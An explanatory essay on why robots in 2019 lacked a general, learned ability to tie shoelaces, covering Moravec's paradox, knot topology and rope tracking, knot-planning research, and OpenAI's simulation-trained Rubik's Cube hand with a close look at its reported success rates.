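# Why robots in 2019 could not tie shoelaces: deep learning and the difficulty of physical skill

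## What deep learning and robots could each do in 2019

Deep learning makes software by adjusting a large mathematical function until its outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody writes out the rules. By 2019, programs made this way played Go better than any human and put sensible labels on everyday photographs. Robot manipulation, the part of robotics concerned with grasping, moving and reshaping objects, had no comparable successes. Factory arms repeated known movements fast and precisely, but no robot had learned to tie a shoelace, which most children learn in their first years of school.

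"Learned" is the important word in that sentence, and it has a fairly exact meaning.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in other numbers, such as the colour of every pixel in a photograph, passes them through a series of layers, and outputs an answer, such as a score for each of a thousand possible labels. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sums, for instance replacing negative sums with zero. A "deep" network has many layers.

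Training sets the weights, which start out random. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the answer is from the correct one, and uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error slightly. Each step replaces a weight w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. Millions of such steps can produce a very good function. The slides for MIT's *6.S191 Introduction to Deep Learning* (2019) call networks "excellent function approximators", with the condition "when they have training data".

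Researchers compare networks using a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way of scoring. They keep the test problems out of the training data so that a network can't score well just by storing the answers.

The function a robot has to learn is called a policy, which turns what the robot senses (camera images, joint angles, sometimes forces) into its next movements. In the purest version, which *A Case for Robot Learning* (mlberkeley) calls end-to-end learning, one network turns raw sensor readings into motor commands, with no human-written code in between.

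There are two main ways to train a policy. In imitation learning, people record demonstrations of the task, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces what the person did in each recorded situation. In reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, the policy acts, a program gives it a numerical reward (say, one point for a win), and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. This requires a huge number of attempts. Each attempt takes very little time in a computer game, but a real robot arm needs several seconds and wears out with use.

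### The record in images, games and text

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, dates the field's take-off to 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published the best results yet on ImageNet, a benchmark in which software has to name the object in a photograph. By 2015 the best networks made fewer errors on it than a trained human volunteer, who got about 5 per cent wrong. (The scoring is lenient: an answer counts if the right label is among the top five guesses.)

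Soon afterwards, in 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of its five games of Go against the champion Lee Sedol, as Tobe reported in *Google's Go-playing AI system beat Korean grandmaster 4 out of 5 games*. DeepMind had first trained it on millions of positions from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing itself, without data from human games, and according to Wikipedia it beat an early competitive version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. Deep reinforcement learning also produced better-than-human scores on video games. More recently, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fluent prose, though the prose often lost coherence.

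Most of these impressive results come from problems that a computer can represent completely. Go, for example, has exact rules, can be simulated perfectly and ends with an undisputed winner. Quanta Magazine (2018) reported that self-taught systems could learn a game from scratch to a world-beating level within hours, but that researchers were struggling to make the same methods work outside games.

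Networks that did well on an image benchmark could fail badly on photographs from elsewhere, partly because every collection of pictures has quirks that a network can exploit. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* gives an example from an early dataset, Caltech101, in which fish were easy to detect because they were the only objects with water behind them. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award announced in 2019 for his part in creating deep learning, said that machines were "still very, very stupid," according to Massive Science.

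Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* that computer vision turns images into information, but a robot has to act on them, so a wrong label becomes a wrong movement. They drew up a six-level scale of the learning abilities a robot's vision would need, and put the leading object detectors of the day at level zero. Those detectors recognised the kinds of object in their training data and attached a confidence score to each, but the score was not a reliable probability. A detector could mistake something unfamiliar for a familiar object with high confidence. It would reach level one by getting its uncertainty right, and level two by recognising when an object was of an unknown kind.

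### The record with real objects

*Trends and challenges in robot manipulation* (Billard and Kragic, 2019), a review in *Science*, describes industrial robots as skilled where the setting is repetitive and engineers know the shape, weight and material of every part in advance. The earliest factory arms followed fixed paths and needed each part to be in exactly the same place. By 2019, an arm could use a camera to find a part on a conveyor belt and adjust its path, as long as the part was in full view. Objects that were transparent or half hidden under others still caused trouble.

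The hardware at the end of the arm was crude. Most robots had a parallel-jaw gripper, which pinches objects between two stiff fingers and usually has no sense of touch. Billard and Kragic compare using one to picking things up with a numb thumb and index finger. The common alternative was a suction cup, which they rate as unbeatable for getting hold of an object but much less useful for turning it or fitting it into a tight space. Both suit pick and place, the staple warehouse robot job of lifting an item and putting it down somewhere else.

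This precision was expensive to set up and easily disrupted. Alberto Moel and Clara Vu of Veo Robotics wrote in a September 2019 company blog post, *Even If Machines Could Think, They Can't Do A Thing About It*, that automating one step of a manufacturing process took a team of engineers months or years, and up to millions of dollars of equipment. If the screw holes on a part moved, production stopped until somebody reprogrammed the machine. Research robots could be just as specialised. Columbia Engineering's *Humans beat robots hands down*, an article from August 2018, describes one that assembled an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, using a software model of each piece and how the pieces fit together. It could not have assembled a different IKEA product.

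Some laboratory robots in 2019 could learn physical skills, but only narrow ones. In November of that year, thirteen researchers met in Japan to discuss whether deep learning was the answer for robots. *From natural to artificial embodied intelligence* (Jamone, Grzyb and Ogata, 2019), the report of that meeting, contrasts the triumphs at Go and video games with results in robot learning that were promising "yet still in very limited settings". It cites a robot that learned to grasp objects from 50,000 tries over 700 hours, and a humanoid that learned a repeatable folding task in 2017, so there was some precedent for robots learning to handle soft materials. A month before the meeting, OpenAI had shown a robot hand, trained in simulation, that could turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. In Jamone's summary, a robot might learn one task in one environment but could not carry the skill over to new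 tasks and places.

Soft objects were the hardest to handle. Cutting, bending or inserting something changes its shape. A robot that plans its movements needs an accurate model of that change, and engineers mostly didn't have one. Billard and Kragic wrote that no robot could "easily hand-wash dishes, button a shirt, or peel a potato".

### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists noticed this pattern long before deep learning and named it after Hans Moravec, who built some of the first robots to steer by camera. In 1988 he wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to get them to perceive and move as well as a one-year-old.

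Moravec's explanation was evolutionary, and he had set it out four years earlier in *Robots That Rove* (1984). Computers of the day did arithmetic millions of times faster than people, yet one in his laboratory took five hours to drive a camera-equipped cart across a room. He argued that evolution had been working on animals' senses and muscle control for about a billion years, but on common-sense reasoning for perhaps a million. He considered deliberate, high-level thought a cultural invention a few thousand years old, "little more than a parlor trick", which people do so badly that a machine doesn't have to be very good to beat them.

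Moravec backed this up with a calculation. An average computer in 1984 could add a million large numbers in a second. He estimated that one hundred-millionth of a human brain's neurons, rewired as an efficient adding machine, could add a thousand per second, so a whole brain rewired this way would be 100,000 times faster than the computer. Brains are slow at arithmetic because almost none of their neurons are organized for it. A large part of the brain is organized for seeing and moving, so at those tasks a computer has to compete with something close to the brain's full computing power.

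In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) adds a second reason, which seems more useful for thinking about shoelaces. Programmers can write down a procedure that people carry out consciously, such as long division, but not one that runs below awareness, because nobody can observe it in themselves. Billard and Kragic similarly note that one person can show another how to do something with their hands, but can't easily convey how much force to apply or how much friction to expect. That is a reason to train a policy on examples instead of programming it, but it also means that a video of the task leaves out part of what the policy needs.

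The evolutionary account held up only partly in 2019. Moravec thought the main shortage was computing power, and in 2000 he estimated that matching the brain would take around 100 trillion calculations a second. By 2019 a single top-end graphics processor, the kind of chip researchers use to train networks, could do about that many at low precision. Vision is as ancient as grasping, so the age of a skill can't explain why deep learning had made a good deal of progress on vision but very little on manipulation. The supply of examples is a likelier explanation. The internet was full of photographs for people to label, but nobody had a comparable stock of recorded hand movements and forces. Billard and Kragic judged that simulators did not yet model friction and soft materials realistically enough to make up for the shortage.

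The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected more generally that the paradox reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it can't be used to predict which ones will turn out easy or hard. The paradox did, however, accurately describe robots in 2019.

### What the shoelace claim means

Taken literally, the claim that robots could not tie shoelaces in 2019 is false. In 2018, five mechanical engineering students at the University of California, Davis, built a machine that ties them. The project allowed no more than two motors and a budget of $600 (Choi, Thai and colleagues, *Shoe Tying Robot*, 2018). Hackaday's *Shoelace Tying Robot With Only Two Motors* (2018) describes two hooks worked by clever gears, and Boing Boing's *Robot that ties shoes* (2018) identifies the knot as the "bunny ears" kind, which starts from two loops.

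The shoe sits on a dedicated platform with two gearboxes on either side, according to Digital Trends. One motor supplies all the movement. The other slides a gear into different positions to select which action the first motor drives, according to *Robot Ties Your Shoes for Only $600!* A cheap hobbyist circuit board runs the sequence.

The students' machine is a lovely piece of engineering, but it doesn't contradict the claim about learning. The students worked out how to tie a bow and built their solution into gears and control code. The machine learned nothing from examples or trial and error, and it works only with one arrangement of shoe, platform and hooks. It could not tie the same shoe on a person's foot with the lace twisted under the tongue.

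The Davis machine helps show where the difficulty lies. Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, pointed out in the Columbia Engineering article that people with prosthetic hooks learn to tie their own shoes, so a simple mechanism will do "if you have the right intelligence behind it". The Davis machine also has hooks, but it can tie the knot because the students decided in advance where everything would be, whereas a person with a prosthesis looks and adjusts.

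The narrower claim to examine is therefore that in 2019 no robot had a general, learned ability to tie shoelaces. "Learned" means that the movements come from a trained policy, and "general" means that the policy dependably handles shoes, laces and starting positions that were not in its training data. Nobody can prove such an absence outright, but people in the field were making the same claim at the time. Moel and Vu used this example. They described the job from when a jogger feels a shoe come loose to the final check of the bow, asked whether readers knew of any machine that could do it, and said they didn't either. They wrote this a year after the Davis machine, which doesn't contradict them because they were asking for the whole loop of sensing, acting and correcting.

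Part of the claim no longer holds. In 2024 Google DeepMind showed a robot that had learned to tie a shoe, although Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Taught a Robot to Tie Shoes Very Poorly* judged that most children could do better. The demonstration did not mean that robots could tie shoelaces in general, and in December 2025 the episode notes for The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg*, an interview with a leading roboticist, still listed the task as too complex for them.

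## What tying a shoelace demands of a robot

An ordinary bow is two half-knots, one on top of the other. In the first, the two ends of the lace cross and one tucks under the other. The second is tied the same way but with the lace folded, and the folds form the two loops. Daily-Diamond, Gregg and O'Reilly compared two versions of this bow in *The roles of impact and inertia in the failure of a shoelace* (2017). In the strong version, the half-knots are tied in opposite directions (left over right, then right over left) and the bow lies flat. In the weak version, a relative of the granny knot, both are tied in the same direction and the bow twists as it tightens. The researchers fixed bows to a pendulum, hung 3-gram weights on the free ends and banged the bows against a surface for up to 15 minutes. Eight of the 15 strong bows came undone, as did all the weak ones.

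Mathematically, neither version is a knot. Someone could glue the two tips of the lace together and still work the bow loose without cutting it, so Wang, Bell and Balkcom call it an "unknot" in *Towards arranging and tightening knots and unknots with fixtures*. This is why a tug on the ends unties a shoe. But if something holds the two loops in place, the same tug tightens the bow.

### The bow, movement by movement

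The robot first has to find the ends of the lace and see where each half runs from its eyelet to its tip, though the two halves look identical. If one half lies across the other or under the shoe, the robot has to straighten the laces before it can start tying. A gripper that closes a few millimetres off target picks up nothing, or both strands. *ALOHA Unleashed* (Zhao, Tompson and colleagues, 2024), the work behind Google DeepMind's shoe-tying demonstration, reports that success fell from 70 per cent with the shoe centred and the laces spread outwards to 40 per cent when the shoe could be turned by up to 45 degrees and the laces lay as they fell. If the laces tangled or the shoe tipped over, the policy could not recover.

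Next, one end goes over the other, then under it through a narrow gap. The gripper is usually too big to fit through, so it pokes the tip in, lets go, and grips it again on the far side. This is awkward because the lace moves when released. Bell and Balkcom write in *Knot Tying with Single Piece Fixtures* that, without sensing, it is "nearly impossible to guess where the string is". The robot then pulls the half-knot snug against the shoe. A person can feel the resistance rise, but a camera shows only the slack disappearing. Friction alone must then keep the half-knot tight, and a slippery lace may loosen during the next step.

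To form the first loop, the robot folds one lace back on itself and pinches the base with one gripper. The jaws now hold two strands, and if one slips, the loop changes size, but the jaws cover the spot where the slip happens. The free end must also stay long enough that tightening doesn't pull it through the knot. This gripper can do little else until the second loop is through.

The other gripper must carry the second lace around the base of the loop without hitting the first gripper or dragging the loop along. The direction of the wrap determines the handedness of the second half-knot. If the robot wraps the lace the wrong way, the result still looks like a bow, and the mistake may not be noticeable until the wearer starts walking.

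The next movement is probably the hardest. The robot must push a fold of the second lace, not its tip, through the small opening under the wrap and catch it on the other side. The lace and grippers block the cameras' view of the opening, which people find with their fingertips. If the gripper catches the wrong strand, the half-finished bow may collapse, and if it pulls the tip through with the fold, the bow has only one loop.

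Finally, the robot tightens the bow by pulling the loops apart. Too little force leaves it loose, and too much on one side draws that side's free end into the knot. Surgeons have a similar problem with stitches, because a knot that is too tight can cut off the blood supply. The Hangzhou government's *Slipknots designed to give surgical robots sense of touch* (2025) describes a thread with a slipknot that comes undone at a set force. In operations on mouse bowels, a robot using this thread locked each knot at 1.3 newtons, roughly the weight of 130 grams, compared with 2 to 3 newtons for a robot without it. The arm stops when a camera detects that the slipknot has released, so the robot needs no force sensor, but ordinary shoelaces have no such signal built in.

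### How many numbers describe a lace

A robot that plans its movements needs a description of the objects in front of it, which engineers call the state. For a rigid block, six numbers are enough, three for its position and three for the way it is turned. A lace can bend anywhere, so in principle it needs infinitely many. In practice, researchers approximate the lace as a chain of points. A chain of 50 points, each with three coordinates, takes 150 numbers.

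These numbers are not all independent, because a lace barely stretches and the distance between neighbouring points is nearly fixed. Those 49 constraints leave about 101 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, ignoring twist and speed. Two grippers control the position and direction of the lace at two places, which accounts for at most 12 of these. Gravity, stiffness and friction determine what the rest of the lace does.

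The robot also has to work out those 150 numbers from its cameras. A depth camera measures the distance to whatever is in front of it and returns a cloud of points on the visible surfaces, but not their order along the lace. The lace also hides part of itself wherever one strand passes under another, which is called self-occlusion, and tying a knot consists largely of creating more of these crossings. Each crossing leaves a gap in the cloud, with two strands going in and two coming out, and the software has to match them correctly. A wrong match produces a different knot from the one on the shoe.

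Software for this has improved. *UniStateDLO* (Lv, Yu and colleagues, 2025) fits a chain of 50 points to ropes and cables, using a network trained on 300,000 simulated images. The network makes two rough estimates. One uses the overall shape of the point cloud and stays plausible when much of the cord is out of sight. The other uses the measured points around each part of the cord. It is precise where the camera has a clear view but very inaccurate elsewhere, and its average error rose from 3.8 millimetres to 39 when the researchers hid half the cord. A diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step, then combines the two estimates. The error of the combined estimate was 3.5 millimetres with nothing deliberately hidden and 9.3 with half the cord hidden.

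That is good work, but it would not be enough for tying a bow. The laces in the pendulum experiment were 2 millimetres thick, so an error of 9 millimetres is more than four lace widths, enough to put a strand on the wrong side of its neighbour. Lv and colleagues' simulated cords were 5 to 20 millimetres thick, and their training sequences avoided tangles, so a half-tied bow would involve thinner cord and more crossings than the system was trained on.

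Following a cord through a video is easier in one respect, because the previous frame gives a good first guess. In a test that started from the correct shape, with half the cord hidden, Lv and colleagues' tracker was off by an average of 7.2 millimetres after 30 frames, compared with 11.6 and 28.3 millimetres for two earlier trackers. If a point jumps implausibly far between frames, which suggests that the tracker has lost the cord, the software starts again from a single image.

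Cloth is harder to model than a lace because it needs a mesh of points instead of a chain and can fold over itself in two directions. Researchers have begun to use diffusion models for cloth too. A necktie is somewhere between a lace and a cloth. In *TieBot* (Peng, Lv and colleagues, 2024), a two-armed robot learned to knot one from a video of a person doing it. The software estimated a sequence of meshes from the video and used them as intermediate goals for training in simulation. The real robot succeeded in five of ten trials.

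### Contact and friction

Even a robot that knew the exact shape of a lace could not reliably predict what a pull would do to it, because of the contact between its strands. In the standard textbook model, two touching strands behave in one of three ways. Let N be the force pressing them together and μ the coefficient of friction, a number that depends on the materials.

- **Sticking:** as long as the pull along the surface is smaller than μN, the strands don't move against each other, and friction exactly cancels the pull.
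- **Sliding:** once the pull exceeds μN, the strands slip, and friction opposes the movement with a force of about μN.
- **Released:** if the strands separate, N is zero and so is the friction.

Each case has its own equations of motion, and the switch between them is abrupt. A strand that stays still under a pull just below the limit can slide several centimetres under one just above it. Each contact can switch separately, so a bow with seven crossings and one contact at each would have 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations of sticking, sliding and released contacts. A real bow also has long stretches of contact.

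A robot doesn't know the coefficient of friction, μ, and the force that a wrapped lace can hold is very sensitive to it. *Knot grasping, folding, and re-grasping* (Wang and Balkcom, 2018) points to the capstan equation as a model for string wrapped around string. If a cord goes around a post through an angle θ (in radians), a small tension T on one side can hold back a pull of up to T·e^(μθ) on the other. One full turn multiplies the small force by 6.6 if μ = 0.3 and by 12.3 if μ = 0.4, so an error of a third in μ nearly doubles the answer. *Biomechanics of surgical knot security*, a review of laboratory tests, reports that friction in a knot depends on the roughness of the surface, the area of contact and the form of the knot, so a robot can't look up the right value for a shoe it has never seen.

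Stiffness matters less for thin laces. Daily-Diamond and colleagues tried to measure it in their laces and got values about as small as the measurement error, so they concluded that it hardly matters compared with friction. Stiffness matters much more for a cable, which may spring back when the gripper lets go.

The same researchers filmed a runner's shoe with a high-speed camera. The bow barely changed for many strides, then friction gave way and it came undone, often in less than two strides. Each impact loosens the centre a little and lets some lace slip from the loop to the free end. A longer free end swings with more force while the shrinking loop resists less, so the slipping accelerates. A robot would have trouble telling by inspection whether its finished bow would last all day or fail in ten minutes.

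### The comparison with Go

By some measures, Go is a much bigger problem than tying a shoelace. The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. But both players see the whole board, and a stone placed slightly off-centre still counts as on the same point, so small physical errors don't affect the game. A program can play out thousands of continuations in memory, and each move would have the same result on a real board.

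A small error in moving a shoelace can change which knot the robot ties. If the tip arrives 3 millimetres too low, it may go under a strand instead of over it. The robot can try out movements in simulation first, but it has to estimate the lace's shape and guess its friction coefficient, and the simulator has errors of its own. A bow takes many movements, and each one starts with the lace wherever the previous movement actually left it.

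A knot does have something like a position in a board game. A lace can lie in infinitely many shapes, but each crossing has only two possibilities, depending on which strand is on top. Mathematicians have studied knots in these terms for about a century, and roboticists have borrowed a lot from their work.

### Knots as lists of crossings

A Gauss code describes a knot as a list of its crossings. With the knot laid loosely on a table, you follow the string from one end to the other and number the crossings in the order they appear. Each time the string reaches a crossing, you write down its number, with a plus if this strand is on top and a minus if it is underneath. An overhand knot, the simplest one, gives 1+ 2− 3+ 1− 2+ 3−. Wang and Balkcom's code for the shoelace bow has seven crossings and therefore 14 entries. Moving the string or stretching a loop leaves the code unchanged as long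 as no crossing appears or disappears, so the code replaces 150 continuously varying numbers with a short list.

A few standard moves change one list into another. Three are named after the mathematician Kurt Reidemeister. The first twists the string into a small loop, which adds one crossing. The second slides one stretch of string over another, which adds two, and the third shifts a strand past an existing crossing. String with loose ends needs a fourth, the cross move, which takes an end over or under another part of the string. Tying a knot then becomes a search for a route through a graph whose points are states and whose lines are moves, and computers are good at that kind of problem.

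The graph grows quickly with the number of crossings. *TWISTED-RL* (Freund, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) counts one state with no crossings, four with one, dozens with two and hundreds with three. Its count stops well short of the seven crossings in a bow.

### Planning knots before 2019

Robots were tying knots decades before deep learning. Wang and Balkcom's history of the subject starts in 1985, when Inoue and Inaba used an arm and stereo cameras to tie a knot around a ring. By 2006 the topological approach, which describes the state of a string by its crossings, was well developed. That year Takamatsu, Morita and colleagues used it in *Representation for knot-tying tasks* so that a robot could learn a knot by watching a person, and Freund and colleagues still use their encoding. Wakamatsu, Arai and Hirai (2006) presented a planner that worked out the sequence of crossings, then where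 to grasp the string and which way to move it. They concluded that, in theory, one hand with four degrees of freedom could tie any knot in a string lying on a table.

The "in theory" claim doesn't account for having to let go of the string and grasp it again. Wang and Balkcom calculated how many fingers a robot would need to avoid re-grasping, if the string stayed taut between fingers that never slid or let go. For a knot with k crossings, 2k fingers are enough to hold the finished shape and 6k − 2 are enough to tie it. A bow has seven crossings, so 14 fingers are enough to hold it and 40 are enough to tie it. These are upper limits, and a cleverer method might need fewer. Children manage with ten because they re-grasp constantly, which Wang and Balkcom consider one of the more difficult things for a robot to do in practice.

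Another approach is to control the string so tightly that the robot has nothing to sense. Wang and colleagues 3D-printed a block with a channel in the shape of a loose bow and blew string through it with compressed air. They then took the block apart, leaving the string wrapped around a set of rods. Two motors pulled the ends while the rods held the loops in place, as fingers would. The device tightened a bow in all ten trials, with no sensors. Bell, Wang and colleagues' *Knot-tying with four-piece fixtures* reports times under half a second and 99 per cent repeatability for simpler knots. Industry has purpose-built machines as well. Snack and Bakery's *How aXatronics robot learned to tie ribbons on chocolate boxes* describes one that ties bows for a confectioner in Ohio. Like the students' machine at Davis, these devices avoid almost everything that makes the task difficult. Each new knot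 needs a new fixture, and the string has to start in the right place.

### Planning knots since 2019

Later researchers kept the graph of crossings and used learning to find the movement that makes each crossing. Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Topological Motion Primitives for Knot Planning*, built a planner with three levels. The top level searches the graph for a sequence of crossings. The middle level uses neural networks that take the rope's current shape and generate a curve for the gripper to follow, and a simulator checks whether the curve produces the intended crossing. The bottom level is a controller that carries out the plan on a real robot and corrects it as a camera tracks the rope.

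A person gave the demonstrations by clicking on a picture of the rope to mark where to grasp it, where to pass it and where to let go. The networks then improved by reinforcement learning in simulation, which greatly reduced the number of movements the planner had to try. An overhand knot takes at least three movements. When the rope started out curved, a simpler method that interpolated between the demonstrations had to try as many as 1,428, while the trained networks always needed fewer than five. The planner also found a way to turn an overhand knot into a more complicated, star-shaped one, after a person had pulled out one end of the rope to make room.

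Yan and colleagues showed that the plan could run on a real robot but gave no success rate. They also left out pulling a strand from underneath existing crossings, which they thought might take two arms. Tying a bow requires a very similar move. By 2021, other researchers had used a two-armed robot to knot rope off the table, as described in *In-air Knotting of Rope using Dual-Arm Robot based on Deep Learning*.

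*KnotDLO* (Dinkel, Navaratna and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ties an overhand knot with one arm and no learned movements. It tracks the rope with a camera and calculates each grasp from the rope's crossings. The system succeeded in 8 of 16 trials, while earlier systems that learned the task had succeeded in between 38 and 66 per cent. The first move worked 94 per cent of the time and the second 87 per cent, but the third, which pokes the tip through the loop, worked only 62 per cent of the time. By then the tracker often had the crossings wrong, so the researchers had the robot look for the tip nearest the middle of the tangle instead. The test conditions were also favourable. The blue rope stood out from the background, green tape on one end let the software tell the ends apart, and the robot did not have to tighten the knot.

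Freund and colleagues removed the human demonstrations. Their policies learn by reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward of +1 for the intended change in the crossings, 0 for no change and −1 for any other change. Random handling of a tangled rope mostly untangles it, so an untrained policy rarely encounters a complicated knot. An earlier version of the system collected more than 165 million examples over three weeks and had to discard over 99 per cent of them. The new version saves every complicated state it reaches and later starts practising from there. It can also make several small adjustments before attempting a crossing, whereas the earlier version was limited to a single movement.

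With half an hour for each knot, the best variant tied 61 per cent of a mixed set of three-crossing knots, none of which the older system had tied, and 26 per cent of a set with four crossings. All of this happened in simulation, where the program knew the exact position of every part of the rope and the gripper floated freely with no arm attached.

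## Training in simulation: the robot hand and the Rubik's Cube

Reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than a robot can make, so researchers usually run it in simulation, as Freund and colleagues did with their knots. According to MIT Technology Review's October 2019 article *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube*, it often takes millions of attempts. At one attempt a minute, a million attempts would take one robot almost two years of working day and night. The robot's erratic movements while collecting data could also endanger people nearby.

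A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move. Researchers can run thousands of copies at once and put a dropped object back in the hand instantly. But every simulator represents properties such as friction and stiffness somewhat inaccurately, and training tends to produce a policy that depends on those errors. Such a policy may score almost perfectly in simulation and then fail on the real robot. Roboticists call moving a policy from simulation to a real robot sim-to-real transfer.

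In the best-known attempt at this in 2019, OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube without any practice on a real one (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). One part of the system, a network that located the cube in camera images, learned entirely from computer-generated pictures. When the researchers kept the lighting, colours and camera positions the same in every picture, the network's learning failed to transfer to real images. It misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees on generated images and by 129 degrees on real ones. When they varied the lighting, colours and camera positions, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

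### Training across many simulators

Varying the simulator in this way is called domain randomisation, and it can cover physics as well as pictures. Before each practice run, the program picks new values for the object's mass, the friction of the fingers, the delay in the motors and other properties. A policy that works with all of these values is more likely to work with the real ones, which nobody knows exactly. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told MIT Technology Review that in an earlier version of the project, OpenAI had varied the strength of gravity and even "which way gravity points".

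Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward over all these simulated worlds:

J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr(T) ], with λ drawn from P(φ)

- θ is the set of weights in the policy network, and J(θ) is the score that training tries to raise.
- λ is a list of numbers that fixes one version of the simulator, such as the cube's size and the friction of each finger.
- P(φ) is the probability distribution that supplies λ. Here φ is the list of upper and lower limits for each number, and every value between the limits is equally likely.
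- r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each time step of a practice run, which ends at step T.
- γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- E means the average over many draws of λ and many practice runs.

Akkaya and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.998. Their policy chose a movement 12.5 times a second, so a reward 28 seconds away counted half as much as an immediate one. The policy received a small reward for every step that brought the cube closer to its goal, 5 points for reaching the goal, and a 20-point penalty for dropping the cube.

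The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and limits how far the policy can change in one update. The expectation comes from a second network, which estimates how much reward is still to come. This network is used only during training, so the researchers could give it the exact position of everything in the simulator. The policy received only the kind of noisy measurements it would get from the real hand.

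### How automatic domain randomisation works

The limits in φ are hard to choose. If they are too close together, the policy won't transfer, but if they are too far apart, it fails so often at first that it has almost nothing to learn from. In 2018 the OpenAI team had taught the same hand to turn a solid block, adjusting the limits manually between tests on the robot. For the cube they introduced automatic domain randomisation, which adjusts the limits during training.

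Each parameter starts with a range of zero width, at a value calibrated to the real hand. The program then repeats the following steps.

1. It picks one parameter at random and sets it to one end of its range, for instance the largest cube so far. It draws all the others from anywhere within their ranges.
2. It runs the policy in the resulting simulator and counts how many goals the policy reaches before it fails, up to a maximum of 50.
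3. Once it has 240 counts for that end of the range, it averages them and clears the record.
4. If the average is 20 or more, it moves that end outwards by a small, fixed step. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the end inwards. Otherwise it leaves the range alone.

About half of the practice runs are tests of this kind. In the other half, the program draws every parameter from within its range. The policy learns from both kinds of run.

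One step changes the size of the cube by about 0.3 per cent, or less than a fifth of a millimetre. By the end of training, the size ranged from 49 to 66 millimetres, roughly 50 steps each way from the starting size. The simulated cube weighed between 36 and 158 grams, and gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8).

Starting with narrow ranges also speeds up learning. On the block-turning task, policies trained with fixed ranges from the beginning learned more slowly, and wider ranges slowed them further.

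This procedure can only vary effects the simulator already includes. To make up for some of the missing ones, the team added a network with random weights that interfered with the motor commands and pushed the cube. They had also tried training a network to be as disruptive as possible, but the random one gave better results. They thought this was because varied disturbances help transfer more than highly disruptive ones.

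The policy also has a memory, so it can adjust to the particular cube it is holding. In 10,000 simulated runs, the average time to turn the whole cube over fell from about 5.6 seconds to about 4 as each run went on, and wiping the memory made the policy slower again for a while. A small separate network could predict from the policy's memory, with over 80 per cent accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, even though the policy had not been trained to record the cube's size.

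### The October 2019 experiment

The robot, fixed in a cage, was a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial product with 20 independently driven joints. A motion-capture system tracked lights on the fingertips, and three cameras filmed the cube so that the vision network could estimate its position and orientation. In most trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its six faces and sent them by Bluetooth. The team had rebuilt a shop-bought "smart" cube for this because the original could only register quarter turns.

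A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out which faces to turn. The policy then had to carry out rotations, which turn the top face by 90 degrees, and flips, which bring a different face to the top.

Training took several months on 64 graphics processors and more than 29,000 ordinary processor cores, and gave the policy about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Even with randomisation, the researchers had to get the simulator's physics approximately right. They built the cube from 26 solid pieces and rounded the edges, because with sharp edges it kept jamming. They also compared the simulated fingers with the real ones and corrected how the joints moved. On a simplified cube with only two working faces, this correction alone raised the average number of successful rotations from 4.8 to 14.3.

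Each policy had ten trials on the real hand. All the trials used the same scramble, which the researchers drew at random using competition software. The scramble took 26 rotations and 17 flips, or 43 steps in all. To save labour, the researchers started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which requires the same handling as solving it. A trial ended if the hand dropped the cube or spent more than 128 seconds on one step. If the hand finished the scramble, it began undoing the scramble, up to a limit of 50 steps.

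| How the team set the ranges | Source of face angles | Average steps | Reached step 22 | Reached step 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, two weeks of training | Sensors in cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatically, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatically, months | Sensors in cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatically, months, widest ranges | Sensors in cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
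| The same policy as in the row above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The two success rates that most news reports repeated come from the fourth row. OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), gives 60 per cent for scrambles that need 15 rotations and 20 per cent for a "maximally difficult" one that needs 26. Both figures come from the same ten trials. Six trials got through the first half of the scramble, which contained 15 rotations and 7 flips, and two of them got to the end.

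The individual counts were 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13 and 5, so one trial failed with a single step to go, and two barely reached halfway. With only ten trials, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the true success rates run from 31 to 83 per cent for the half scramble and from 6 to 51 per cent for the full one. "Maximally difficult" also overstates the scramble's difficulty. No position of the cube needs more than 26 quarter turns, but only about three need that many, and this ordinary scramble almost certainly had a shorter solution.

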